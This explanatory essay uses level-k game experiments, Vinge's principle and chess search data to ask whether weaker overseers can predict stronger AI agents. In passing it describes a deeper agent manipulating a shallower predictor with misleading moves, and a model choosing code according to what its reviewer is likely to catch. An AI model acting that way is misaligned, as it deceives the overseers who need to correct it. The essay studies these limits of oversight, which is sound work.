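# Can weaker overseers predict stronger agents? What level-k experiments show

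## What does it mean to reason at level k, and to predict someone at a higher level?

An overseer is a person or AI system responsible for checking, forecasting or correcting another AI system. Often the overseer is the less capable one, as when a programmer reviews code from a model that writes it faster and better, or when developers use a small model they trust to watch over a larger one they don't. It would help the overseer to know in advance what the stronger system will do. One argument that this is partly impossible is that anyone who could name every move of a superhuman chess program could play superhuman chess by making those moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, extends the argument to agents that build other agents. Whoever approves the successor's design has to do so without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

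The argument does not establish how large the failure is. An overseer who reasons one step fewer than the stronger agent might predict it almost correctly, or so badly that the forecast is useless. Behavioural economists have collected evidence on a closely related question since the 1990s, mostly by studying how people predict other people. They use level-k models, in which each player of a game reasons a limited number of steps about the others and assumes that everyone else reasons fewer steps.

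Games are useful for measuring how far people reason because the experimenter sets the payoffs, and so can work out the best choice for any belief a player might hold. In a well-chosen game, each further step of reasoning leads to a different choice, so people's choices show how many steps they took. In *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey of the field, Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) add that theories of strategic behaviour are very sensitive to the details of a setting, which experimenters can control in a laboratory. But these games are artificial, and nobody in them oversees anything.

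### Guessing two thirds of the average

In the standard game, all players pick a number from 0 to 100 at the same time, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a fixed prize. Researchers call it the beauty contest because in 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest.

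A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given a player's belief about what others will do. For example, a player who expects an average of 60 should pick 40 (ignoring the small effect of their own number on the average). Level-k models are a theory of how players form that expectation.

Level-k models start with a level-0 player, who does not think about the other players and is usually assumed to choose at random. In a game where players pick numbers between 0 and 100 and try to guess two thirds of the average, random picks average 50. A level-1 player believes that everyone else is at level 0, so expects an average of 50 and picks two thirds of it, 33.3. A level-2 player believes that everyone else is at level 1 and picks two thirds of 33.3, or 22.2. Level 3 picks 14.8 and level 4 picks 9.9. Level k picks 50 × (2/3)^k, where k is the number of steps of "what will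 they do, given what they think I will do" behind the choice.

Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0. Everyone picking 0 is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices where no player can gain by changing their own pick alone. The average cannot exceed 100, so a pick above 66.7 makes no sense. If nobody picks above 66.7, a pick above 44.4 makes no sense either, and so on down to 0. Economists call a game dominance-solvable when repeatedly ruling out inferior choices in this way solves it. Textbook theory therefore predicts that everyone will pick 0.

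Crawford and colleagues point out that level-0 players need not exist, since level 0 may be only a level-1 player's picture of everyone else. That picture still matters because every higher-level guess is a multiple of the average guess expected from level 0. In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) put 72 students into two-person teams and had each student write a message to persuade a teammate of a proposed number. Research assistants coded the reasoning in the messages. Eleven students (15%) showed no strategic reasoning, and their numbers averaged 49.8, almost exactly the textbook value of 50. The 35 students whose messages revealed a starting belief about level-0 players put the average at 57.6. A level-1 player who starts from 57.6 picks 38.4, instead of the 33.3 that follows from 50.

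That is a small shift, but in other games a wrong assumption about level 0 can make the inferred levels completely wrong. Wang and colleagues also tested a game with ten boxes in a row, holding the numbers 11 to 20. Players receive the number in the box they choose, plus a bonus of 20 if they land immediately to the left of their opponent. If level 0 takes the 20 in the rightmost box, each higher level chooses one box further left. In one version the number 19 sits in the leftmost box, nine steps away, and people choose it often. Under that assumption about level 0, they would be reasoning at level 9. A simpler explanation is that they choose 19 because it is a large number. Eight of the 31 players whom the assistants classed as level 0 in this game proposed it.

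### What people actually pick

For *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), Nagel ran the two-thirds game with 67 people in four sessions, for a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) a round. The first-round average was 36.73, and nobody picked 0. Almost half of the picks were near the level-1 or level-2 guess, and across Nagel's versions of the game, only 6 to 10 percent showed three or more steps of reasoning. When Nagel changed the multiplier from two thirds to one half, the picks moved down but still clustered around one and two steps from 50. Some thirty years later, Wang and colleagues got a statistically indistinguishable average of 36.56 from their students.

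Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw the results after each. The numbers fell towards 0, but Nagel found that people mostly reasoned as far as before from a new starting point, rather than learning to think further ahead. Measured from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common choice stayed at about two steps throughout.

A single guess is weak evidence of how a player reasons. Suppose a player deletes all picks above 66.7 as senseless, assumes the others will average the midpoint of what remains, and picks two thirds of that. The result is 22.2, the same guess that level 2 reasoning gives. Crawford and colleagues describe an experiment by Costa-Gomes and Crawford that distinguished the two methods, using 16 two-person guessing games with varying limits and multipliers. Of 88 people, 43 matched the exact guesses of one rule in at least seven games: 20 followed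 level 1, 12 level 2, three level 3 and eight the equilibrium. The results favoured chains of best responses over deletion. This is reassuring for the study of prediction, because choosing a best response requires much more forecasting of what other people will do than deleting senseless options does.

A pick reveals a player's observed level, which may be lower than their cognitive bound, the highest level at which they can reason. Someone who can follow the argument all the way to 0 should still pick 33.3 if everyone else is guessing at random. Researchers disagree about how much of a person's level reflects ability and how much reflects their guess about the other players.

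### The cognitive hierarchy model

A level-3 player in the model so far believes that the entire room is at level 2, which is a strange thing to believe. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, gave each player a more sensible belief: a mixture of all the lower levels. They assume that the share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

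where τ (tau) is the average level and the only number that researchers have to estimate. The share at level k is τ/k times the share one level down, so each further step loses proportionally more people. Camerer and colleagues motivate this with the limits of working memory.

A level-k player knows the relative shares of the levels below and assigns nothing to any other level. The player's belief about the share of others at level h is

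g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)] for h below k, and 0 for h equal to k or higher.

In words: cut the true distribution off just below the player's own level, then scale up what remains until it sums to 1.

Camerer and colleagues suggest τ = 1.5 as a reasonable value for a new game. With that value, 22.3% of players are at level 0 and 33.5% at level 1. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is in one of these two groups, and so scales their shares up to 40% and 60%. The expected average is then 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and the player picks two-thirds of that, or 26.7. This calculation leaves out the other 44% of players, about 25% at level 2 and 19% at higher levels.

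| Level | Share of players (τ = 1.5) | Share missing from this player's model | Guess if all others are one level down | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.3% | no model of others | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33.5% | 77.7% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25.1% | 44.2% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 12.6% | 19.1% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 4.7% | 6.6% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The two models differ on whether players' beliefs about others become more accurate as k rises. In the cognitive hierarchy model they do, because players only fail to account for others at their own level or above, who make up a shrinking share of the population as k rises. In the simpler model, beliefs become less accurate, as Camerer and colleagues note, because a level-4 player, for example, assumes everyone else is at level 3, when very few people are.

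The share of players that someone's model leaves out also depends on the group. Camerer and colleagues estimate τ at 1.1 for Nagel's students, 3.0 for students at Caltech and 3.7 for a sample of game theorists. A level-2 player's model leaves out 30% of the players in the first group and 80% at Caltech. *General Social Agents* (2025) still uses Camerer and colleagues' model as a benchmark for predicting human play, with level 1 the most common and 90% of players between levels 0 and 3.

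### Everyone believes that everyone else is shallower

Both models, and the subject as a whole, rest on the assumption that every player believes all the others reason less deeply. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues, 2026) expresses both models in one formula, in which a level-k player gives level h a weight proportional to p^(k−h) × f(h), where p lies between 0 and 1. When p is 1, the formula gives the cognitive hierarchy model. As p approaches 0, all the weight moves to the level just below the player, which gives the simpler level-k model. Whatever the value of p, the player puts no weight on level k or above.

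Camerer and colleagues offer two psychological reasons for assuming that players overlook others who reason at their own level or higher. People do not always understand the limits of their own reasoning, so a player may not notice that further steps exist. People are also overconfident about their skill relative to others, so they overlook their equals too. The assumption is also practical, because a player who allows for others at the same level has to find a self-consistent belief, and the models are meant to avoid that circular problem. When Camerer and colleagues tested a version that allowed for same-level players on five data sets, it fitted worse.

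Computer scientists arrived at the same structure without a theory of overconfidence. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys programs that predict an opponent by simulating its reasoning, including its simulation of them. The programmer has to stop this regress somewhere, usually with a fixed guess at the lowest level. Each program therefore models its opponent as reasoning less deeply than it does, and when two such programs meet, at least one of those models is wrong.

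Direct evidence for the assumption is more limited than its popularity suggests. In experiments designed to test it against a rival account, *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) reports "downward looking beliefs", but only "in some games".

In these models, a level-2 player fails to anticipate a level-3 player by assumption, because the designers set the probability of meeting one to zero. A good fit to the numbers people pick in a crowd therefore cannot show whether those people could predict a deeper thinker if they had to. Oversight also differs from these models in that an overseer usually knows the other system is more capable, whereas a level-k player is unaware that anyone else reasons more deeply. Only experiments can show whether knowing this helps.

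### Predicting the move and predicting the result

Predicting a stronger agent can mean two different things. Action prediction is forecasting which move or answer the agent will choose. Outcome prediction is forecasting the result of its choices, such as who wins, without forecasting the choices themselves. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, gives the example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but is confident that the car will end up at the airport. That confidence requires only knowing that the friend wants to get there, plans competently and knows the roads.

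*Vingean uncertainty*, an essay on reasoning about smarter agents, gives a sharper version. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each possible next move by Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and a second program, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random from those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs in every position, yet the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. So the forecast of the result must rely on knowledge missing from the move forecasts, namely that Deep Blue selects moves because they lead to wins. Very simple games are an exception, because an observer who knows the best play can predict the moves as well.

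In the two-thirds game, predicting an action means forecasting the number another player will pick, and the prediction error is the distance in points between the forecast and that number. To predict the outcome, an overseer could bet on the deeper thinker, as the chess example suggests, but that bet would have lost in Nagel's first round. The target was 24.5, two thirds of the average pick of 36.73, so a level-2 player choosing 22.2 was much closer than a level-4 player choosing 9.9. Extra steps of reasoning help a player win only if the player also has an accurate picture of the others. To forecast an outcome, an overseer therefore needs to know the agent's goal and have evidence that the agent is good at the particular task, and it may lack either.

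Other prediction targets lie in between. Albrecht and Stone describe programs that infer an agent's goal, its plan or its general style of play. A predictor that knows the plan often still can't tell which action comes next, because many plans do not fix the order of their steps.

### Three kinds of gap

The sophistication gap is how much further the predicted party reasons than the predictor. Experimenters create this gap in three main ways. They can classify people's levels from their choices, or program an artificial opponent to reason to a set depth, and then count the steps between the two sides. They can give one side more incentive to think hard and tell the predictor about it. Or they can pair predictors with people or AI models that score higher on some test of capability.

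Estimated levels vary with stakes, cognitive ability and experience. Camerer and colleagues found that the average estimated level in a guessing game was roughly twice as high when people played for $4 a round as when they played for $1. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) asked people for their strategies, and their beliefs about other people's strategies, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Higher levels were associated with higher cognitive ability and more experience.

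Prizes, test scores and levels are not interchangeable, however. A larger prize gives a player more reason to think, but we can't infer from its size how many steps of reasoning the player will add, and a player who has already reached the cognitive bound will add none. Test scores mix reasoning about others with knowledge, memory and speed. Ten points on a test don't correspond to a fixed number of levels, so we can't directly apply an error measured per level in a guessing game to two AI models that score ten points apart on a benchmark.

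## Why should a shallower reasoner fail to model a deeper one, and how should its error grow?

Camerer and colleagues suggest that level-k players overlook anyone who thinks as far ahead as they do partly because they are overconfident. An overseer who knows that the other system is more capable can correct for overconfidence, but two other arguments imply that this overseer would still fail. First, when programs hold beliefs about other programs' beliefs, a program with k layers of belief can represent only opponents with fewer layers. Second, according to Vinge's principle, a player cannot predict every move of a stronger player.

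Both arguments are about whether prediction can be perfect. Neither gives the size of the error, which depends on the game. We can calculate the error for simple games, and researchers have measured something close to it in chess.

### Why k layers of belief cannot hold an equal

Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, use a framework in which each program has a belief about its opponent's type. A type consists of the opponent's aims and the opponent's own beliefs. Those beliefs concern the first program, so they include a guess at its aims and beliefs, and so on. To stop this regress, the programmer usually lets a level-k program consider only opponents at level k−1, who consider only opponents at level k−2, until the chain reaches a player who simply reacts to recent moves and has no picture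 of anyone. (Alon and colleagues number that player −1, so their levels run one lower than those in level-k models.)

Suppose the programmer drops the restriction and lets Ann, a level-2 program, consider that Bob may also be at level 2. A full description of Bob then includes his beliefs about a level-2 Ann, whose own description includes her beliefs about a level-2 Bob, and so on without end. If the programmer keeps the restriction, Ann's model of Bob is finite, but it can't match a Bob who reasons as far as she does or further. Watching him for longer doesn't fix this, because Bayesian updating only moves probability among the possibilities Ann started with, and this Bob wasn't one of them.

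Alon and colleagues conclude that deeper players can manipulate shallower ones. In one of their test games, chance selects one of two payoff tables. The row player knows which table applies, and the column player has to infer it from the row player's moves. A shallow column player treats each move as an honest response to the true table. A deeper row player can simulate that inference and choose moves that make the wrong table look likely. The column player's errors are then worse than random noise, because the opponent is causing them, and each misleading move makes the column player more confident of the wrong answer. (The remedy that Alon and colleagues propose is an alarm for behaviour that fits none of the player's models.)

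The logic is sound, but it limits only players who model an opponent by stacking one layer of reasoning on another. In the two-thirds game, a player can find the Nash equilibrium without any layers by solving x = (2/3)x, which gives 0. That solution describes an opponent who reasons through infinitely many steps. Nagel's results showed that it describes most people wrongly, but self-reference is not the cause of that error.

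A predictor can also ignore the opponent's reasoning. Albrecht and Stone describe a method from 1951 called fictitious play, in which a player counts how often the opponent has made each choice and expects the same frequencies in future. This works only if the opponent's habits are stable and simple enough to learn. Albrecht and Stone note that even when the opponent is a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of internal states, learning its rules from its behaviour is NP-complete, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

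The infinite loop also arises only if the opponent's choice depends on what it expects the predictor to expect. A model writing a sorting routine has no reason to consider what the reviewer will predict. But if the model chooses code based on what the reviewer is likely to catch, the reviewer faces the same loop as the column player. The self-reference limit therefore matters most when the overseen system is trying to evade oversight.

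### What Vinge's principle rules out

A weaker player who could predict every move a stronger player would make could play those moves, and so would not be weaker. This proof by contradiction is called Vinge's principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write something like the story of the first human with amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his memory of the rejection letter from the editor John Campbell: "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

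The contradiction arises only if the weaker player's predictions are always right. A weaker player can correctly predict four moves in five without contradiction, as long as the misses do enough damage. If that player plays the moves they predict the stronger player would make, their misses must together lose at least as much as the difference in strength between the two. One terrible miss per game could account for the entire difference. The principle therefore implies that some of an overseer's predictions will be wrong and that those errors will matter, but not how many there will be.

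Arbital limits the principle to predictions "without machine aid". This limit matters because, as a reader's comment on the entry points out, a person could in principle predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through all its calculations on paper, though the commenter concedes that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. Machine aid makes this kind of prediction practical for modern AI systems, because developers can run a copy of a model on an input and see what it does before the original acts. This only works as a forecast if the copy receives the same input and any random choices come out the same way. An overseer who has to approve a system before deployment doesn't yet know what inputs it will receive.

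Extra time can also make up for lower ability. *Quantifying Depth and Complexity of Thinking and Knowledge* (Biswas and Regan, 2015) compared the moves of human chess players with the moves that Stockfish, a chess program, preferred after a deep search. Players rated around 2600, with at least 90 minutes for the game, chose Stockfish's move 54% of the time. Players at the 2013 World Blitz Championship had a similar average rating (2611) but only three minutes each plus two seconds per move, and they chose Stockfish's move 47% of the time. Players rated around 2200, with normal time limits, chose it 49% of the time.

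A 400-point advantage in chess rating normally means winning about 90% of the points. Yet the weaker players with more time matched Stockfish's moves slightly more often than the stronger players with less time. The comparison is rough, because the groups faced different positions and the players were choosing their own moves rather than predicting Stockfish's. Still, the result is encouraging for an overseer who can spend an hour on something a model produced in seconds.

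The principle also fails where the weaker party already plays perfectly. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where a superhuman player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. The entry adds that this holds only if the players can do nothing except make moves in the game. A machine that could turn its circuits into a radio and bribe a bystander would have other options.

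Knowing the best strategy does not always let someone predict actions either. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against a perfect opponent is to choose each move with equal probability, so even someone who knows this can predict the next move correctly only one time in three.

Failing to predict an agent also does not show that the agent is stronger. Arbital notes that a program may surprise people by searching for solutions where they rarely look, yet be less competent than they are overall. Many anecdotes about AI systems doing unexpected things describe this kind of surprise.

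### What a surprising move reveals

*Vingean uncertainty* also contrasts how an observer should react to surprises from Deep Blue and from RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue makes a move that its human opponent thought unlikely. The opponent should now expect to do worse, because Deep Blue probably had a good reason for the move that the opponent missed. If RandomBlue, which draws its moves at random from the opponent's forecast, makes the same move, the move is probably bad and the opponent should expect to win sooner.

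So the right response to an unexpected action depends on how competent the observer believes the agent to be. An overseer who finds a strange line in code from a much stronger programmer has reason to think it serves a purpose. If the two want different things, that purpose is a reason to worry. If the line is a mistake, the overseer's respect for the programmer makes them more likely to let it through.

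The example also shows that forecasts can be perfectly calibrated without helping an observer predict the next move. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, the observer can give each one a probability of 5%. Over many such positions, Deep Blue will play 5% of the moves that were given that probability, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

Observers can sometimes infer something about an agent's methods without knowing its goal. Someone who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could guess that its builders wanted to move electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. An overseer can learn about a smarter agent this way, but it most needs to know the agent's goal.

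### How error grows in three simple games

In the two-thirds game, a level-k player expects everyone else to be at level k−1, and so to pick 50 × (2/3)^(k−1). If the others are really at level m, they pick 50 × (2/3)^m. The prediction error is the difference:

50 × [(2/3)^(k−1) − (2/3)^m]

A level-1 player expects the others to pick 50. If they are also at level 1, they pick 33.3, so the player is wrong by 16.7 points even though the others reason no further than the player does. The error grows to 27.8 points if the others are at level 2, 35.2 at level 3 and 40.1 at level 4. It never exceeds 50, because nobody can pick a number below 0.

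Writing g for the sophistication gap, m − k, turns the same formula into

50 × (2/3)^(k−1) × [1 − (2/3)^(g+1)]

The part before the brackets is the number the player expects, which is also the largest error the player can make. It depends only on the player's own level. The part in brackets is the share of that maximum the player reaches, and it depends only on the gap. The share is 33% with no gap, 56% with a gap of one level, 70% with two and 80% with three, so most of the error comes from the first few levels.

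The formula also shows that a predictor becomes much more accurate by reasoning further, even if it still reasons less deeply than its opponents. A level-3 player facing level-6 opponents is wrong by 17.8 points, almost the same error as a level-1 player makes against other level-1 players.

In the cognitive hierarchy model, error levels off much sooner. With an average level of 1.5, a level-2 player expects an average of 40. The others' picks never fall below about 22.3, however far they reason, because very deep players know that many players are shallow. The level-2 player's error therefore cannot exceed 17.7 points, compared with 33.3 in the simpler model. A predictor's error about a deeper player depends partly on whom the deeper player expects to meet.

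Other games produce different patterns. In Wang and colleagues' ten-box game, the boxes are numbered 11 to 20 from left to right, and each level chooses one box further left than the last. A level-1 player expects the opponent to take the 20, so the error grows by one box per level until level 9, which takes the 11. No box lies further left, so a level-10 opponent's best response is to take the 20, as the level-1 player expected, and the error falls to zero.

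In rock-paper-scissors, the choices repeat much sooner. Suppose level 0 always plays rock. Level 1 expects rock and plays paper, level 2 expects paper and plays scissors, and level 3 expects scissors and plays rock, the same move as level 0. A level-1 player expects rock, so they correctly predict a level-3 opponent's move without understanding the opponent's reasoning. In general, a level-k player predicts correctly when the opponent is at level k+2, k+5, and so on.

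| Gap (levels) | Two-thirds game, level-1 player | Two-thirds game, level-2 player | Two-thirds game, level-2 player in the cognitive hierarchy | Ten boxes, level-1 player | Rock-paper-scissors, any player from level 1 up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7 points | 11.1 points | 13.3 points | 1 box | wrong, draws |
| 1 | 27.8 | 18.5 | 16.1 | 2 boxes | wrong, loses |
| 2 | 35.2 | 23.5 | 17.2 | 3 boxes | right, wins |
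| 3 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 17.5 | 4 boxes | wrong, draws |
| Largest possible error | 50 | 33.3 | 17.7 | 9 boxes | wrong two times in three |

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who reasons two levels further than their opponent loses every round. This result depends on the players never learning, but it shows how experiments can mislead. Researchers who tested only gaps of one and two levels in this game would conclude that predictions improve as opponents become more sophisticated. Whether error grows steadily, levels off or cycles depends on the structure of the game, so an error curve from one game is a poor guide to another unless the two have similar structures.

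When opponents learn, their play is easier to simulate than to calculate. De Weerd and colleagues simulated competitive games between k-ToM agents, which learn from an opponent's moves using k nested layers of beliefs about beliefs. One or two layers gave an agent a clear advantage over simpler opponents, but further layers added little.

The simulations measured how much the deeper player won, not how well the shallower player predicted. A third layer may add little to those winnings because the shallower player's errors have stopped growing, or because they keep growing but the deeper player has no good way to profit from them. The results therefore don't establish that an overseer has little to fear from very deep reasoners, since a game with more ways to profit could give a different result.

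### How often a deeper search changes the move

In chess, researchers can set a program's depth directly. A program that searches d plies (a ply is one move by one side) scores each possible move as if the opponent will reply with the move that a search of d−1 plies rates best. At the end of each line, a formula called the evaluation function scores the position, using features such as the pieces left on the board. This is close to level-k reasoning, with the evaluation function as level 0. Biswas and Regan use search depth to apply level-k thinking to chess in *Measuring level-K reasoning, satisficing, and human error in game-play data* (2015). The match isn't exact, since chess players take turns and see the whole board, and the program models its opponent as using the same evaluation function.

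In a go-deep experiment, a program searches the same position to increasing depths, and researchers record how often its preferred move changes from one depth to the next. If a predictor searches d plies and expects a program that searches d+1 plies to choose the same move, the predictor will be wrong as often as the move changes between those two depths.

Hyatt and Newborn ran such an experiment in 1997 with Hyatt's program Crafty, searching up to 14 plies. Heinz (1998) repeated it with his own program, DarkThought, and recalculated Crafty's results after removing duplicate positions, which left 343. The two columns for that test set below combine his counts for opening, middlegame and the remaining positions. *Factors Affecting Diminishing Returns for Searching Deeper* (Guid and Bratko, 2007) used more than 40,000 positions from World Championship matches. Its columns below cover positions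 that each program scored as level or slightly better for one side.

| Extra ply | Crafty, 343 positions | DarkThought, same 343 | Crafty, 18,038 positions | Rybka, 22,644 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 3 | 36.7% | 39.7% | 36.0% | 28.6% |
| From 5 to 6 | 27.4% | 24.5% | 32.3% | 25.4% |
| From 8 to 9 | 18.4% | 21.6% | 27.8% | 22.5% |
| From 11 to 12 | 16.9% | 15.5% | 23.2% | 19.0% |
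| From 13 to 14 | 15.5% | 13.7% | – | – |

In every column, an extra ply changes the move less often the deeper the search already is, so a one-ply gap does not represent a fixed difference in sophistication. From the top row to the bottom row, the rate of wrong predictions falls by a factor of 2.4 for Crafty and 2.9 for DarkThought on the 343 positions, and by about 1.5 for both programs on the larger set.

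Heinz found no conclusive sign that the rate of new best moves would keep falling beyond 14 plies. Steenhuisen (2005) then ran Crafty to 20 plies and found that the rate falls exponentially with depth. For another program, Rebel, it falls even further, from 38.9% at depth 2 to 10.0% at depth 12 and 0.9% at depth 20. But Rebel's author collected these figures from ordinary games, in which the program sets its own search time. Dados (2002), in *Re: The law of diminishing returns*, pointed out that such programs search deepest when the right move is obvious, for example when they must recapture a piece. Only 795 of the original 113,768 positions reached depth 20, and they were probably the easy ones.

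Rybka was rated more than 250 points above Crafty, and it changed its choice of move less often at every depth. Guid and Bratko attribute this to a better evaluation function. A program whose initial evaluation of a position is more accurate has less to correct by searching further. Guid and Bratko (2007) later added a third program, Shredder, and again found that the effect of searching deeper depends on the quality of the evaluation function. Similarly, in level-k reasoning, a predictor with an accurate picture of level 0 starts much closer to the right answer.

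All these figures compare neighbouring depths, but an overseer may be many steps shallower than the agent. We can't add up the rates to cover a wider gap, because programs often switch back to an earlier move. When Crafty's move changed between 11 and 12 plies, the new move was the one it had chosen at 10 plies in a third of cases.

A better guide is how often the deepest search produces a move that the program had not preferred at any earlier depth, which Heinz calls a fresh idea. In Guid and Bratko's level positions, fresh ideas made up 32% of Crafty's changes at 12 plies, or 7.5% of all the positions, compared with 26% at 4 plies. In that 7.5%, a predictor who had seen the program's choice at every depth from 2 to 11 plies would not have seen the move it chose at 12.

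### Few wrong predictions can still lose the game

In go-deep experiments, the shallower search correctly predicts the deeper one's move between 60% and 86% of the time. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) summarises matches between copies of the same program, in which the copy that searched one ply deeper scored about 80% of the possible points. A program can therefore agree with its opponent about most moves and still lose most of the points, as Vinge's principle allows.

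Monroe Newborn proposed in 1985 that the two quantities move together. If BC(d) is how often the best move changes on reaching depth d, and RI(d) is the gain in rating from that last ply, then

RI(d+1) = RI(d) × BC(d+1) / BC(d)

Crafty's rate of change on the level positions falls from 36.0% at 3 plies to 23.2% at 12. Newborn's formula implies that the twelfth ply adds 64% as much strength as the third. If the formula held generally, an overseer could estimate the size of an agent's advantage from the number of the agent's actions that the overseer failed to predict.

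Heinz objected that a program might switch between several equally good moves at every depth. Its moves would be hard to predict, even though searching further would not make it play any better. Counting wrong predictions gives a mismatch between equally good moves the same weight as a blunder that loses the game.

Human players provide some evidence of how common harmless differences are. Biswas and Regan estimate that Stockfish, at the depth they used, played at a rating of about 2650. Players rated around 2200 chose its preferred move 49% of the time. Players rated around 2700, who were at least as strong as Stockfish by this estimate, chose it only 57% of the time. Closing a gap of about 450 points therefore reduced disagreement only from 51% to 43%.

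How often players found Stockfish's move depended far more on the position than on the player's rating. Biswas and Regan scored each position as more difficult when a chess program revised its ranking of the moves often and late in its search. In the easiest positions, players rated around 2200 found Stockfish's move 85% of the time, and players rated around 2700 found it 91% of the time. In the hardest positions, the two groups found it 32% and 40% of the time, respectively. So if someone predicts a strong chess program's move by asking what they would play, their accuracy will depend mainly on the position.

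The hard positions include traps, in which a move looks best for many plies and then turns out to lose. *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), Kenneth Regan's essay on his work with Tamal Biswas, describes one from the 2008 World Championship match between Vladimir Kramnik and Viswanathan Anand, in which Kramnik captured a pawn on d4 with his knight.

 

When Regan and Biswas ran Stockfish on the capture, the program rated it poor at first and then good at every depth from 9 to 14 plies. At 15 plies it found Anand's reply, a knight move that made one of his pawns unstoppable. Kramnik had missed this move, and he resigned when Anand played it.

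Regan and Biswas define the "depth of satisficing" as the last search depth before a mistake becomes visible, the point at which the player was satisfied and stopped looking. Using only moves that were mistakes, they estimated that this depth rose steadily with rating, from near zero for novices to just over 10 plies for the world's best players. Stronger players' mistakes therefore take a deeper search to expose.

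Kramnik's capture also shows why a shallow predictor may get no warning. Each deeper search from 9 to 14 plies confirmed that the capture was good, so a player who kept checking the move within that range would have become more confident each time.

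## Is a person's level a fixed ability or a guess about others?

We calculated the errors for the two-thirds game as if we knew each player's level. In practice, a predictor has to infer the level from past choices, and the same choice can have two explanations. If Ann picks 22, the level-2 guess, she may be unable to reason any further, or she may be able to but expect the others to be at level 1.

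The difference matters when Ann's opponents change. Suppose she next plays people she believes to be experts. If she picked 22 because she could reason no further, she will pick 22 again. If she picked it because of how she expected the others to play, she may now pick 10, or 0. A predictor who had recorded her as a level-2 player would be wrong by up to 22 points, even though Ann has learned nothing more about the game.

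A player's observed level usually understates their ability, because they can choose to act less sophisticated than they are but can act more sophisticated only by luck. *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control* (Chen, Fong and Lin, 2023) therefore treats an observed level as a lower bound on what a player can do. Similarly, an overseer who judges how far ahead an AI system can think by watching it deal with simple opponents may underestimate it.

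In *Endogenous Cognitive Types*, Potamites and Schotter complained that the literature on cognitive hierarchies gives the impression that people arrive at the laboratory with a fixed type. If they did, researchers could measure each person's level once and use it to predict how that person would play any game.

### Telling people who they are playing

In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012) had 329 undergraduates play the same two-thirds game but varied what they believed about their opponents. Each student played in a group of eight and could win $10. One set of students played each other. In a second set, each student played against seven economics graduate students who had training in such games and had already picked their numbers while playing among themselves. In a third set, each student played against seven computers that picked numbers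 at random.

Players facing the computers don't have to guess how their opponents reason, because the instructions tell everyone that the opponents are at level 0. Anyone who can reason at least one step should pick about 32, even if they could reason further. The answer is slightly below 33.3 because the player's own number counts towards the average. Only 49% picked a number between 30 and 37. Agranov and colleagues conclude that the rest could not manage even one step, but some may not have tried, since the whole exercise took less than ten minutes at the start of a lecture.

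| Opponents | Students | Average pick | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other undergraduates | 91 | 35.1 | 25% | 18% | 8% | 0% |
| Seven graduate students | 99 | 28.6 | 20% | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Seven random computers | 85 | 34.3 | 49% | – | – | – |

The remaining picks were near 50 or fitted no level. The last column shows the clearest effect of facing graduate students. One student in ten picked a number close to 0, which nobody did against other undergraduates. Presumably some students in the first group could also have followed the argument to its end but saw no reason to act on it.

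The other 54 students wrote down eight numbers at once, one for each mix of opponents, from seven computers to seven graduate students. 43% of them lowered their picks as graduate students replaced computers, from an average of 34.3 to 16.2. Their observed level rose from 1 to nearly 3 in a few minutes, without any feedback. Another 44% gave numbers that varied without a pattern and averaged in the 40s whoever the opponents were. Most of the rest gave the same number every time.

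Unlike the players in level-k models, these students knew that their opponents reasoned further than they did. To predict the students' picks, Agranov and colleagues had to add the assumption that each student places the graduate students exactly one level above themselves. A student who picks 22.2 among peers would then expect the graduate students to pick 14.8, and so would pick 9.9. The students whose picks fell did not go nearly that low. They averaged 16.2, which is two thirds of 24.3, so they seem to have expected the graduate students to average about 24. Knowing that their opponents were more sophisticated changed these students' forecasts, but according to Agranov and colleagues, they were mistaken about what the graduate students had chosen.

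### When is another step worth the effort?

If people adjust their level to their opponents, they may also adjust it to how much they stand to gain. Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, built a model in which players behave as if they compare the cost of each further step of reasoning, c(k), with its value, v(k). The cost depends on the player's ability at that kind of game, and the value depends on the payoffs. A player stops at the first level k where

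c(k) ≤ v(k) but c(k+1) > v(k+1)

That level is the player's cognitive bound. Players look only one step ahead because they can't judge the value of thoughts they haven't had yet.

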